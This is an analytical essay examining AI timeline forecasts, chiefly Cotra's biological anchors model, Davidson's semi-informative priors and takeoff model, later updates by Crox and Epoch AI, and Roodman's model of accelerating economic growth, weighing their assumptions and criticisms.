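Hobbhahn's changes together bring the median date forward by 16 years, but they can add at most 12 points to the probability of transformative AI this century, because that probability is already close to the model's ceiling. Slower growth can lower it by 47 points. So growth rates affect the 2100 figure only if they are low enough to leave spending and hardware well short of their limits by then.

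Most of the gap between the superforecasters' results and Cotra's comes from two inputs, a slower fall in chip prices and slower growth in spending, and Hadshar identifies spending as the bigger of the two. The superforecasters' median forecast was that the most expensive training run would cost $35 million by the end of 2024, and their later forecasts implied a doubling every 8.4 years. At that rate a developer in 2100 would spend about $19 billion, less than a hundredth of the $2.4 trillion that Cotra's model allows. Many of them had estimated current costs and added a modest multiple, whereas Cotra had asked what companies would pay for a transformative AI. Developers had already passed $35 million by 2023, so the inputs that most reduce the century probability are also ones that events have contradicted. (The superforecasters would probably have rejected Cotra's framework anyway, and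 the probabilities they gave directly were far lower than the ones the model gave with their inputs.)

Changing several assumptions at once can hide how sensitive the model is. In *Biological Anchors*, Alexander tried halving times of 1.5 years for algorithms and 3.5 years for chip prices, reduced the spending cap from 1% of GDP to 0.1%, lowered economic growth to 2% and changed the weights. The median date moved only from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes "don't really do much". But the faster algorithms partly offset the slower chips and the smaller budget. This is some evidence that the model is stable when a forecaster's errors push the date in different directions, but little evidence of what happens when they all push it the same way.

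### Does the model only restate Moore's law?

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's report rested essentially on one assumption, that Moore's law would continue. Moore's law strictly describes how many transistors fit on a chip, but here it means the falling price of compute. On this view, the anchors add very little, because if the price falls for long enough, developers can afford any amount of compute, even enough to repeat the evolution of animal life.

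Nostalgebraist tested Cotra's compute model by changing how far the price of computing could fall. With no improvement on 2020 computers, the model still gave a 34% chance of transformative AI by 2100. The chance rose to 52% with a roughly 900-fold improvement, and to 78% with the full improvement Cotra allowed.

We can roughly reconstruct the 34%. At 2020 prices, $2.4 trillion buys about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. Better algorithms would by then have cut the median short-horizon training run from 10^31 to 10^29 FLOP, and the lifetime run needs even less. Those two anchors have a quarter of the total weight, and the parts of the other anchors that require less compute can account for the rest of the 34%.

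Falling hardware prices contribute 44 of the 78 points. Each tenfold drop in price adds about six points as the estimate rises from 34% to 52%, and slightly more after that, because Cotra spread her probability fairly evenly over a very wide range of compute requirements. Someone who expects chip prices to stop falling after a thousandfold drop should still get about 50% from this model.

Alexander replied in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that continued hardware progress is one background assumption among many, like the assumption that no meteor hits the Earth first. He argued that the model is still useful because, given those assumptions, it calculates when transformative AI would become affordable. He added that transformative AI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's law fails, so the forecast never depended much on that assumption.

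I would not call either of them wrong, because they are discussing different outputs.

Alexander's answer works for the median date, which depends on the anchors and on how fast developers approach them. Nostalgebraist's objection is stronger against the probability of transformative AI by 2100, because that depends mostly on the limits Cotra set on prices, spending and algorithms.

Nostalgebraist also complained briefly that Cotra had based her forecast of algorithmic progress on a single paper about image classifiers, an issue that turned out to matter more than Moore's law.

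### The error in algorithmic progress

Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research" into algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main component. Her chief source was a study by Hernandez and Brown, who derived a 16-month halving time from six image-recognition models that they retrained to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. They also cited a similar trend in software for a standard set of optimisation problems, where running time on the same hardware halved every 13 months over 21 years. Christiano told Cotra that an older study by Katja Grace, covering six fields, was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

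Cotra then assumed slower progress than Hernandez and Brown had found, for two main reasons. Researchers can't work directly on the efficiency of a transformative AI that doesn't exist yet, as they can on a narrow benchmark. Such an AI might also need separate advances in vision, language and motor control. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" about the size of this adjustment and that some readers would prefer to adjust in the other direction.

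They would have been right. She assumed that better algorithms would increase the value of each FLOP by about 30% a year. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares this with Epoch AI's later estimate of about 200% a year, which means the value tripled annually.

Her adjustment explains only about a third of this error, measured in orders of magnitude. Hernandez and Brown's unadjusted result amounts to 1.7-fold a year, still far below 3.0. Most of the error came from using image recognition as the guide. Alexander says later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet was an easy task, on which researchers had already made most of the possible gains. Leading AI developers were working on much harder tasks with far more room for improvement.

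According to Karnofsky, Cotra's report describes her model as probably too aggressive about the next few years and too conservative more than 50 years out. The model was instead too conservative about the first few years.

### What faster growth does to the date

Alexander says that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and that it actually grew 10.7-fold. The observed figure is the product of 3.0-fold growth from better algorithms and growth in training compute that, by coincidence, was also 3.6-fold. Alexander took many of his figures from John Crox, who updated a later model by Davidson in 2025. Crox himself compares expected growth of 2.5-fold with observed growth of about 12-fold.

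| Comparison | Expected growth per year | Years to grow by 10^12 | Observed growth per year | Years to grow by 10^12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | 3.6-fold | 22 | 10.7-fold | 12 |
| Crox | 2.5-fold | 30 | 12-fold | 11 |

The middle of Cotra's anchors is roughly twelve orders of magnitude above the approximately 10^23 FLOP used to train GPT-3. With Alexander's figures, training compute growing from 2020 would close that gap by about 2032 instead of 2042.

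The two observed figures differ because Alexander and Crox calculated training compute differently. Alexander multiplied separate estimates for spending, chip prices and the length of training runs. Crox used Epoch AI's direct estimate that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, which is slightly more than the product of the separate estimates.

The expected figures differ by more. Crox's 2.5-fold reflects the default settings of Davidson's model, in which hardware efficiency improves very slowly at first. Cotra's own rates for the years after 2025 also multiply to about 2.5-fold. Alexander's 3.6-fold therefore fits the years before 2025 better, when Cotra expected spending to rise steeply. By either baseline, effective compute grew much faster than expected.

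Alexander argues that correcting the rate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current ones. Simple arithmetic supports him. Raising that rate from 1.3 to 3.0 would increase total growth from 3.6-fold to about 8.3-fold a year, enough to cover twelve orders of magnitude in 13 years.

But this leaves out the cap in Cotra's model, which lets better algorithms reduce the compute needed for the medium-horizon anchor by at most a factor of 1,000. At threefold a year, progress would reach that cap in a little over six years, by about 2026. The median medium-horizon training run would then still need 3 × 10^31 FLOP. On her projections of spending and chip prices, developers could first afford that in about 2044, compared with 2045 at her original, slower rate of algorithmic progress.

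Correcting the rate therefore moves the crossing for this anchor only about one year earlier, unless the limit on algorithmic progress is also raised. The 12-year crossing in the table requires more than five orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress, which is more than Cotra allowed for any anchor. Similarly, Hadshar found that adjusting the superforecasters' halving time for algorithms made no significant difference to the model's results.

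So Cotra made one mistake and a related assumption that is doubtful, if not also mistaken. At Epoch AI's rate, efficiency gains would have used up the two orders of magnitude she allowed for the short-horizon anchor by 2024. This suggests that her limits were too tight, though it is not a strict test, because nobody can measure how much more efficiently developers could train a transformative AI. Raising the limits would also increase the probability of transformative AI this century, since more of the long-horizon and evolution anchors would become affordable by 2100.

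### AI that speeds up AI research

A reader of *Draft report on AI timelines* urged forecasters to build variations on Cotra's framework instead of averaging its forecast with those of other methods. Davidson built one such variation in 2023. His model still measures progress by effective compute but drops the assumption that AI doesn't affect its own development.

It works roughly as follows:

1. Developers train AI with more effective compute each year, and the AI can do a growing share of the tasks in the economy, including research tasks.
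2. Once AI can do a noticeable share, investors see how much money is at stake and spend much more on chips and research.
3. AI takes over part of the research into algorithms and chips, so both improve faster.
4. This produces more effective compute, which lets AI do more of the remaining tasks.

Davidson's central estimate was that AI would need two orders of magnitude more effective compute to go from being able to do 1% of tasks to 20%, and another four to reach 100%. He weighted tasks by their economic value in 2020. A task counts once organisations could profitably hand it to AI after at most a year of adjustment, whether or not they have done so. His target therefore depends on what AI can do, like Cotra's, but is harder to reach because it covers every task.

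*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that adding this feedback moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. Crox gives a date of about 2040 for full automation on the model's original settings. Alexander doesn't think the feedback explains why Cotra's forecast was too late, since it had barely begun to have an effect by February 2026.

Crox's update moved the date again, to about 2030. Part of the change came from putting Epoch AI's numbers into the model, which is how Alexander explains all of it. With the new growth rates alone, full automation arrived in late 2034. Crox also reduced the effective compute needed for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. He estimated that the best AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and used Davidson's six orders of magnitude to work out how much further they had to go.

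With both changes, the model gave late 2028. Crox then allowed for slower growth as training runs became too expensive, and considered several scenarios. His central scenario gave 2027–28, his conservative one 2035 and his aggressive one 2026, with a mean of about 2030. The aggressive scenario has already proved wrong, since as of December 2026 AI can't do all the work in the economy.

The growth rates are measured, but the 2.5% is a guess. Crox himself called it hard to ground empirically and thought anything from 1% to 10% was reasonable. His calculation also makes little use of biology. He asked how far existing AI was from doing everything, whereas Cotra had asked how much compute a brain-like AI would need. Because his date of 2030 no longer depends on her anchors, it can't confirm them.

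Epoch AI's GATE model, published in 2025, gives a date of about 2034. It links a compute-based forecast to a model of the whole economy. In the model, investors decide how much to spend on AI based on the returns they expect, automation raises output, and the extra output pays for more chips and research.

These later models changed the forecast date but did little to settle the probability of transformative AI this century. A scenario that ends in full automation in 2030 or 2034 assumes that enough effective compute will produce it. Cotra gave a 10% probability that no amount of compute she considered would be enough.

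### One wrong number, or a method nobody should have trusted?

Alexander concludes that Cotra built a good model but got one parameter badly wrong. She predicted the growth of spending and the price of compute roughly correctly at a time when a billion-dollar training run sounded absurd. AI did improve mainly because developers used more compute and used it more efficiently. No new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected has replaced deep learning.

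He also thinks the strange anchors did little harm. The highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and keeping only a brain-sized AI with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the median date. He thinks this may be a sign that the method worked as intended, but that it could also have been luck.

A critic on LessWrong replied that it was worse than luck, and compared Cotra's model with a back-of-the-envelope estimate, in which people multiply several rough guesses. If each of five guesses is wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the answer will typically be wrong by a factor of about 4.6, which is often good enough. But this only works if people know enough to get each guess roughly right. The critic argued that nobody knew how much compute a transformative AI would need, so careful work on the other steps couldn't make the answer reliable.

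The critic also objected to the claim that the anchors cancel out. Suppose an economist forecasts 2.5% growth next year after giving equal weight to the end of the world and to aliens sharing their technology. Even if the two balance, a prime minister who saw the calculation would doubt the rest of the forecast. The critic thought a process that produces an anchor based almost entirely on nematodes deserves the same doubts.

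This is a fair objection to treating a sensible average as evidence of a sensible method. It is a weaker objection to including the evolution anchor at all, because Cotra meant that anchor as something close to an upper limit and gave it little weight. The criticism matters more for the lower anchors, because they affect the median date much more.

They also disagree about whether a new paradigm has arrived. Since about 2024, developers have improved AI by letting it compute for longer before it answers. Alexander thinks this gain is real but too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. The critic thinks it explains much of the recent progress. He argues that GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. If so, training compute has become a poorer measure of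 progress. A commenter who partly defended Cotra answered that longer computation soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace growth in training compute for long.

It is reasonable, up to a point, to count these gains as algorithmic progress and keep the model intact. But if every new method counts that way, no discovery could show that the framework was wrong.

Hobbhahn's criticism falls between these two positions. He kept the framework but thought it overconfident, because Cotra had entered single values for the rates at which compute got cheaper and algorithms improved. Those rates are uncertain and may change over time. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* had made the same point in February 2022 and argued that the final distribution should be much wider. Cotra spread her probabilities over many orders of magnitude of required compute, but she treated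 the speed at which developers would reach those amounts as almost known.

As a result, Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026. Alexander suggests that if she had used distributions, a formal sensitivity analysis would have shown that algorithmic progress was crucial. That is probably too optimistic, because an analysis that varied the rate but kept the limits fixed could easily have shown little effect, as Hadshar's did. Cotra would also have had to treat the limits as uncertain.

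A wider distribution would have given more probability to transformative AI in the 2020s and 2030s, but also to growth so slow that transformative AI was still unaffordable in 2100. Since faster growth could add at most 12 points to her century probability and slower growth could subtract far more, fully accounting for the uncertainty in 2020 might well have produced a figure somewhat below 78%. The growth observed since then removes part of the reason for lowering the figure, although growth can't continue at this rate without reaching physical and financial limits.

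Alexander's reading fits the evidence on growth better. The quantities in Cotra's model turned out to be worth measuring, and she forecast several of them much more accurately than the superforecasters did. But nobody has yet trained a transformative AI, so nobody knows whether her anchors were right. Alexander says that the corrected model gives 2030, "which matches the current vibes", but this only compares it with other forecasts. Moravec also predicted computing power correctly, but the AI he expected from it did not arrive on time.

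Faster compute growth makes the date less sensitive to uncertainty about the anchors. If the anchors are three orders of magnitude too low, the delay is between five and six years when compute grows 3.6-fold a year and about three years when it grows 10.7-fold, as long as that growth lasts. Faster growth doesn't help if what's missing is something more compute can't provide, such as suitable training environments, which Cotra's 10% doesn't cover. A sceptic who doubles or triples that 10% reserve for such reasons gets a century probability of about 60% to 70%, however fast compute has grown since 2020.

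## What do forecasts from the record of past failure say?

Cotra's model depends on how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI, which nobody knows. Davidson tried to forecast AGI without that knowledge. He imagined somebody who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference usually taken as the start of AI research. Each year since then, this person had received one short message giving the number of AI researchers, the compute they used and whether anyone had built AGI. Davidson asked what this person, in 2021, could reasonably believe about when AGI would arrive. His answer was a probability of 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, the figures in Karnofsky's table.

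### Laplace's rule

The simplest way to reason from an unbroken record comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the chance of a sunrise is unknown but the same each day, and that every value between 0 and 1 is equally probable at the outset. Under these assumptions, the probability of another sunrise after N in a row is (N + 1)/(N + 2).

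For AI, each year of research is a trial, and by the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures. The probability that the next year also fails is 65/66, then 66/67 for the year after, and so on. When we multiply these probabilities, most of the terms cancel, and the chance of no AGI by 2036 is 65/81, or a 20% chance of AGI. The same calculation gives a 55% chance of AGI by 2100.

Davidson rejected this result because the rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success before any evidence comes in. Somebody using it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten years, though ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that fast. The answer also depends on the arbitrary choice of how long a trial lasts. If each trial is a month instead of a year, the chance of success within ten years rises to 99%.

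The optimism of 1956 carries over into later forecasts. Sixty-four failures reduce it, but they are the rule's only reason for doubt.

### A lower starting point

Davidson kept the method of learning from failures but let the user choose the first-trial probability, meaning the chance that the first trial succeeds. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is:

**1 / (N + n/v)**

- 1/N is the first-trial probability.
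- n is the number of failures so far.
- v, which Davidson called the number of virtual successes, controls how strongly failures lower the estimate. A smaller v means a larger effect.

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1. Davidson usually kept v at 1 but preferred a first-trial probability of 1/300. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. The chance of getting through the first n years without AGI is 299/(299 + n).
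2. Given 64 years of failure, the chance of no AGI by 2036 is (299 + 64)/(299 + 80), or about 96%. The chance of AGI is therefore about 4%.
3. The chance of no AGI by 2100 is (299 + 64)/(299 + 144), or about 82%, so the chance of AGI is about 18%.

The figure of 1/300 came from comparing AGI with other achievements.

| Comparison | First-trial probability it suggests | How informative Davidson found it |
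|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build | Above 1/3000; 1/300 on a conservative reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

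For the top row, Davidson listed 11 successful research efforts, which took a median of 75 years. His conservative estimate allows for the failed efforts that this list leaves out. He called all four arguments "fairly weak" and thought that reasonable people could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. A difference that large changes the results a great deal, as the next table shows. The table's figures for 2036 are Davidson's, and the rest follow from the same formula.

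| First-trial probability | By 2036, from the end of 2020 | By 2100, from the end of 2020 | By 2100, from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 55% | 51% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 41% | 38% |
| 1/100 | 9% | 33% | 30% |
| 1/300 | 4% | 18% | 17% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 7% | 6% |

The record of failure has a surprisingly small effect on this forecast. Sixty-four years without AGI lower the annual chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. If we ignored the record and gave every year a 1/300 chance, the probability by 2100 would be 23% instead of 18%. Most of the scepticism comes from the starting assumption, set at 1956, that AGI would probably take centuries. Davidson likewise concluded that people who think AGI is very unlikely by 2036 can't base that view on the long record of failure.

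Moving the start date doesn't change the estimate much if earlier years, when technology advanced far more slowly, get less weight. People have arguably tried to automate their work since ancient times, and counting every year equally from 5000 BC gives only a 0.2% chance of AGI by 2036. When Davidson instead weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the period before 1956 counted as only about 140 to 220 modern years, and the estimate rose to about 3%. Starting in 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable, gives about 5%.

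### The same calculation in 2026

By the end of 2026 the count of failures is 70. The chance of AGI by 2100 is then 1 − (299 + 70)/(299 + 144), or about 17%. The annual chance has fallen from 1/364 to 1/370.

The formula would give the same 17% if AI had not improved at all since 2020, because it takes into account only that nobody has built AGI. A model that can do a day of a programmer's work counts the same as no progress. The small fall is therefore no evidence that the century probability has gone down. It is also no evidence that the prior has held up well, because six years without AGI were likely under almost every forecast.

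Probabilities for nearer dates change more as time passes without AGI. Davidson calculated in advance that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his overall probability of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%.

### Counting researchers

Counting each calendar year as one trial gives 1960, when very few people worked on AI, the same weight as 2020, when tens of thousands did. As an alternative, Davidson counted a new trial whenever the total research effort to date, measured in researcher-years, grew by 1%. This fits a standard economic model of research if each 1% improvement in AI technology has the same chance of producing AGI.

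He took 4.3% a year, the average growth in American research since 1930, as the normal growth rate for a field. The number of AI papers had grown by about 11% a year, so one year of AI research counts as about two and a half ordinary years. This raises the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%.

The difference is much smaller by 2100. If growth in the number of AI researchers returns to 4.3% after 2036, as Davidson assumed, the formula gives roughly 21% by 2100, compared with 18% for calendar years. He also assumed that AI would not add to the effective number of researchers, but he dropped that assumption in his 2023 model, in which AI takes over part of the research. If AI can do much of the work, trials could come far faster than they would with human researchers alone.

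### Counting compute

Davidson also tried counting a trial whenever the compute used in the largest training run grew by 1%. He assumed that compute would become a hundred times cheaper between 2020 and 2036, and that by then the most expensive run would cost between $100 million and $100 billion. He then needed a first-trial probability, and tried four ways to set it:

| How Davidson set the chance of success | AGI by 2036 |
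|---|---|
| Five doublings of compute are worth one doubling of research effort | 11% |
| AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 10^24 FLOP, a brain's computation over 30 years | 12% |
| AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 10^41 FLOP, the computation done by evolution, counting from 10^21 FLOP | 18% |
| An 80% chance spread evenly over the orders of magnitude between 10^21 and 10^41 FLOP | 22% |

He averaged these to about 15%, nearly four times the calendar-year figure.

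But this version uses inputs from the compute-based approach. The price and spending projections and the figure for evolution came from a draft of Cotra's report, and the estimate of the brain's computing power came from Carlsmith. Davidson acknowledged that using biology "departs somewhat from the spirit of the report". If Cotra's projections are wrong, Davidson's compute estimates are wrong too, so their agreement with hers is weaker evidence than it seems.

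Counting compute also gives a strange result when we update it. The version with a 50% chance of AGI by 10^41 FLOP starts from 10^21 FLOP. The largest run in 2020 was about 2.5 orders of magnitude above that starting point, and Davidson's assumptions imply a run of about 3 × 10^35 FLOP by 2100, which gives a 35% chance of AGI this century. Since 2020, training compute has grown 3.6-fold a year, or by more than three orders of magnitude in total. If we count that growth as failed trials and keep the same endpoint for 2100, the chance falls to about 25%.

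So the faster developers scale up without reaching AGI, the lower the probability this version gives, even if each larger model is much more capable than the last. A higher endpoint would offset some of the fall. Still, few people who watched those models improve would take them as evidence that AGI is further away.

### From three counts to one forecast

To combine the counts, Davidson gave calendar years, researcher-years and compute a weight of 30% each, and gave the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He chose these weights by intuition, then adjusted them according to how likely the failure to build AGI by 2020 was under each version. If failure had a 50% chance under one version and a 25% chance under another, the first version's weight would double relative to the second's.

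The adjustment slightly favours the more sceptical versions. It also raises the weight on AGI being impossible, to about 13% by a rough reconstruction. The weighted average probability of AGI is 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

If we remove Cotra's inputs by splitting the 30% weight on compute between the other two counts, the estimates are roughly 5% by 2036 and 17% by 2100. Those inputs therefore affect the near-term figure quite a lot but add only about three points to the probability for the century. A sceptic can reasonably treat the 2100 figure as nearly independent of them, though it still depends heavily on the choice of 1/300.

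### What the reviewers disputed

Davidson published three academic reviews with his replies. In his reply to the philosopher Alan Hájek and co-reviewer Jeremy Strasser, he discusses at length the objection that AI research is not a series of independent trials. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, because researchers first had to make many discoveries that build on one another.

In response, he tested models in which AGI requires several separate achievements. In these models, the chance of success starts near zero and rises over the decades. When he held fixed the chance of success in the first hundred years, splitting AGI into two achievements raised the 2036 estimate from 4.2% to 5.4%, and splitting it into a hundred raised it to 6.9%. A model in which the achievements had to come in order gave results within a factor of two of his original model's after about 50 years.

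This answer works only for somebody who has no idea how many achievements are still missing. Davidson also calculated the chances for a known number, using Laplace's rule as an illustration. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 20% if one achievement is missing but only 0.8% if three independent ones are. By 2120, the chances are 61% and 22%. He left this calculation out of his forecast because it requires a judgement about the state of AI, which his imagined person in isolation couldn't make. A sceptic who can name three unsolved, unrelated problems has a good argument for a figure below Davidson's, at least for the near term. The argument is weaker if solving one problem helps with the others.

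Another reviewer thought Davidson's range was about as reasonable as any, but objected to summing up the uncertainty in a single probability. We would give heads a 50% chance both for a coin we know is fair and for a coin we know nothing about, although we are far less sure about the unknown coin. This reviewer preferred to keep several probability distributions and choose actions that limit regret if the worst case is true. He also expected the report to have missed important factors, such as a government hostile to AI research or a war to stop a rival from building AGI. Davidson accepted that it probably had, and described his results as one perspective on the question.

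The point about the coins seems right, so we should readily revise the 20% when better evidence arrives, since it depends on a loose analogy with 11 past projects.

In *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), the economist Robin Hanson began by complaining about mathematical papers that scatter their key assumptions through the text. This criticism partly applies to Davidson's published report. The assumption that growth in research slows after 2036, which lowers the estimate for 2100, appears only in footnotes.

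A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, Epoch AI's 2022 guide to the framework, went much further and argued that the prior was "useless" because building AGI had no clear "first trial" to which anyone could give a sensible probability. I think this goes too far, since we can state Davidson's assumption without mentioning a first trial. His assumption is that a serious scientific field had about a 25% chance of building AGI within a hundred years of sustained effort, and people can meaningfully disagree about that number.

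### Counting insights

A related approach, the insights-based model, counts discoveries. As Epoch AI describes it, the model starts with a probability distribution for the share of the necessary insights that researchers have already found, then assumes they will find the rest at a constant rate. Its creators estimated that rate by fitting a straight line to discoveries since 1945 that they judged at least as significant as the LSTM, a type of neural network for processing sequences such as text. The model gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median date after the year 3000.

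If insights accumulate at a constant rate from 1945, researchers will have about twice as many in 2100 as they had in the early 2020s. A 15% chance by 2100 therefore implies that AI research has probably found less than half of what it needs. The historical data on discoveries can't test that assumption.

The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful, and Epoch AI notes that it could be wrong in either direction. Later insights may be harder to find because researchers made the easy discoveries first, or they may come faster because far more people and money are now devoted to finding them.

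The agreement between the model's 15% and Davidson's 20% mostly reflects similar assumptions about how long a hard problem can stay unsolved. If insights arrive at a constant rate, counting them is much like counting years. The model also uses a Pareto distribution by default, which gives substantial probability to very large totals, and Davidson showed that his own framework includes Pareto distributions as a special case.

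### A useful check, or ignored evidence?

Epoch AI found that outside-view models give later dates than inside-view ones, largely because they assign so much probability to the distant future. It suggested that these long delays correspond to futures in which AGI needs several unforeseen breakthroughs.

The best argument for taking the low figures seriously is that detailed arguments about AI have misled able people before. In 1988, when Moravec made his failed forecast for 2010, Davidson's calendar-year formula would have given AGI a 6% chance by then. Forecasters who work on AI also read the same reports and talk to one another, so an error can spread among them. Someone who knows only how long the field has been trying is at least unlikely to be swayed by excitement over a new model.

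But a rule that gives AGI a small chance every year will look right in every year except the one in which AGI arrives. Its success against Moravec's forecast therefore doesn't show that we could use it to tell when AGI is close.

The best argument against the framework comes from Davidson's own account of when it is useful. He wrote that it isn't worth using if the evidence it leaves out is reliable and informative. For example, nobody needs a prior for the next iPhone's release once Apple has announced the date, or for the number of transistors on a chip when they can measure the current number and its rate of growth. In 2021 he could fairly say that AI had no comparable measure of the distance to AGI. The main disagreement now is whether it has one. The prior should count for little if the length of task that AI can complete is a good measure of that distance, but it should still carry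 considerable weight if AI could keep improving on such tasks and still lack something essential.

One reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* argued for an earlier date without using any evidence about AI's abilities. The reader reasoned that interest in when AGI will arrive grows as it approaches, so most people who ever ask the question must live shortly before it arrives. If their number grows exponentially, a typical one lives one doubling time before AGI. At 11% growth a year, that would be less than seven years. But the argument would have given an equally short wait at any earlier time when the field was growing that fast, and everyone who used it then would have been wrong. The result also depends on who counts as asking the question.

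Davidson meant the prior only as a starting point, and his later work examines some of the evidence it leaves out. *Tom Davidson*, his staff profile at the research organisation Forethought, lists a September 2026 article arguing that data shortages would slow but not prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI.

Using the calendar-year figure of 17% as a final answer gives no weight to anything AI has become able to do since 2020. Davidson's combined figure of 20% already includes some of the growth in compute and research, so a forecast that starts from it has to avoid counting that growth twice.

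## Does the history of economic growth point the same way?

Davidson's prior draws on about 70 years of AI research. The record of economic growth goes back more than 10,000 years, and extending it forward gives a much earlier date for transformative change than his prior does. World output has tended to grow faster as it got larger. If that tendency continued, growth would become explosive (more than 30% a year) around the middle of this century, and AI is the most likely thing to make that possible.

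### Why growth could speed up

Growth can accelerate because many people can use the same idea at once. Two factories can't share a worker's time without each getting less of it, but both can make full use of the same design. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) illustrates this with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Twice the workers, machines and skills produce twice as much, and better technology doubles that again, so output rises to four units. The next generation can then invest four times as much, which raises each input from two units to six. Output rises from 4 units to 36, a ninefold increase, compared with a fourfold increase in the first generation.

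For most of history, this feedback worked through population growth. More output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that this loop stopped around 1880, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. Output per person in the leading economies has since grown by about 2% a year without speeding up.

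AI that could replace workers would restore the feedback loop in which higher output leads to more researchers, whose work raises output further. An economy can't turn extra output into more human researchers very quickly, but it could use that output to build more chips and run more AI researchers on them.

### Roodman's equation

A simplified version of Roodman's model has one equation:

**dY/dt = aY^(1+b)**

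- Y is world output.
- a is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- b is how strongly the growth rate rises with output.

In this model, output Y grows at a rate of aY^b. If b is zero, the growth rate never changes. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, estimated b at 0.55, so the growth rate doubles each time output rises about 3.5-fold.

Any b above zero sends output to infinity at a definite date. If the current growth rate is g, the time left is:

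**1 / (b × g)**

With 3% growth and b = 0.55, output would become infinite in about 60 years. Growth would take 30 years to rise from 3% to 6%, another 15 to reach 12%, and about 8 more to reach 24%. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into 60 years. Roodman's data end in 2019, so output would become infinite in about 2080, and growth would pass 30% about six years earlier.

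Roodman's own median date for infinite output is earlier, 2047, because his model calculates current growth from the size of the economy rather than from recent growth. In most of his data, larger economies grew faster, and the economy of 2019 was by far the largest yet, so the model's median prediction for 2020 was 7% growth. Actual growth had averaged about 3.5% over the previous two decades. Starting at 7%, the formula gives 26 years instead of 60, because it skips the first doubling of the growth rate, which takes the longest.

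The full model adds depreciation and random shocks, which Roodman hoped would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. They did not. Starting from 2019, the chance that output never becomes infinite was about 1 in 10^69. He also tried different versions of the data:

| Data | Median date of infinite output |
|---|---|
| Preferred version, from 10,000 BCE to 2019 | 2047 |
| Starting in 1 million BCE | 2041 |
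| Starting in 1 million BCE, with yearly figures after 1950 | 2060 |
| Earliest figures cut by 63%, later ones by less | 2050 |
| Earliest figures raised 2.7-fold, later ones by less | 2043 |
| Preferred version, but ending in 2000 | 2031 |

The result is fairly robust to its inputs, since large errors in the ancient figures move the projected date by only a few years. The last row is more worrying, because adding 19 years of data made the projected date 16 years later. Infinite output was therefore projected to be almost as far away in 2019 as in 2000.

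An older forecast of this kind has already failed. In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and projected, evidently as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, but the population growth rate peaked in 1968.

Roodman did not expect infinite output either. He took that projection as a sign that an economy whose growth rises with its size is unstable, and could collapse as well as take off. When he added natural resources that economic activity uses up, the simulated economy grew explosively and then crashed. But he thought that if the long-run pattern continued, there would be another economic explosion of some kind, most plausibly caused by AI.

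But the model doesn't include AI. Its only variable is world output, and AI is a separate hypothesis about what could produce such growth. Davidson mentions other possible causes, including artificial wombs and computer emulations of human brains.

Davidson's explanation of the slowdown is the best defence of the theory, but it also makes Roodman's date of 2047 even less useful as an AI forecast. Roodman's model in effect assumes that more output leads to more people, which stopped being true in rich countries around 1880. If AI let the labour supply grow with output again, the model might describe what would follow, but it can't predict when such AI will arrive.

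### Steady acceleration or a few jumps?

It is hard to establish whether growth sped up gradually before the Industrial Revolution. Roodman calculates world output in 10,000 BCE by multiplying an estimated 4 million people by a subsistence income of $400 a year. For much of the time before 1500, he had to fill in average income by assuming that it rose with population. Published estimates of past population rarely differ by more than 30%, but Roodman notes that historians have copied and adjusted one another's figures, so this agreement is only weak evidence that the estimates are accurate.

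His tests with altered data raise or lower all the ancient figures together, by an amount that shrinks smoothly towards the present, so a gradual acceleration remains gradual. The tests therefore can't show whether the true history was instead a few long periods of steady growth with jumps between them.

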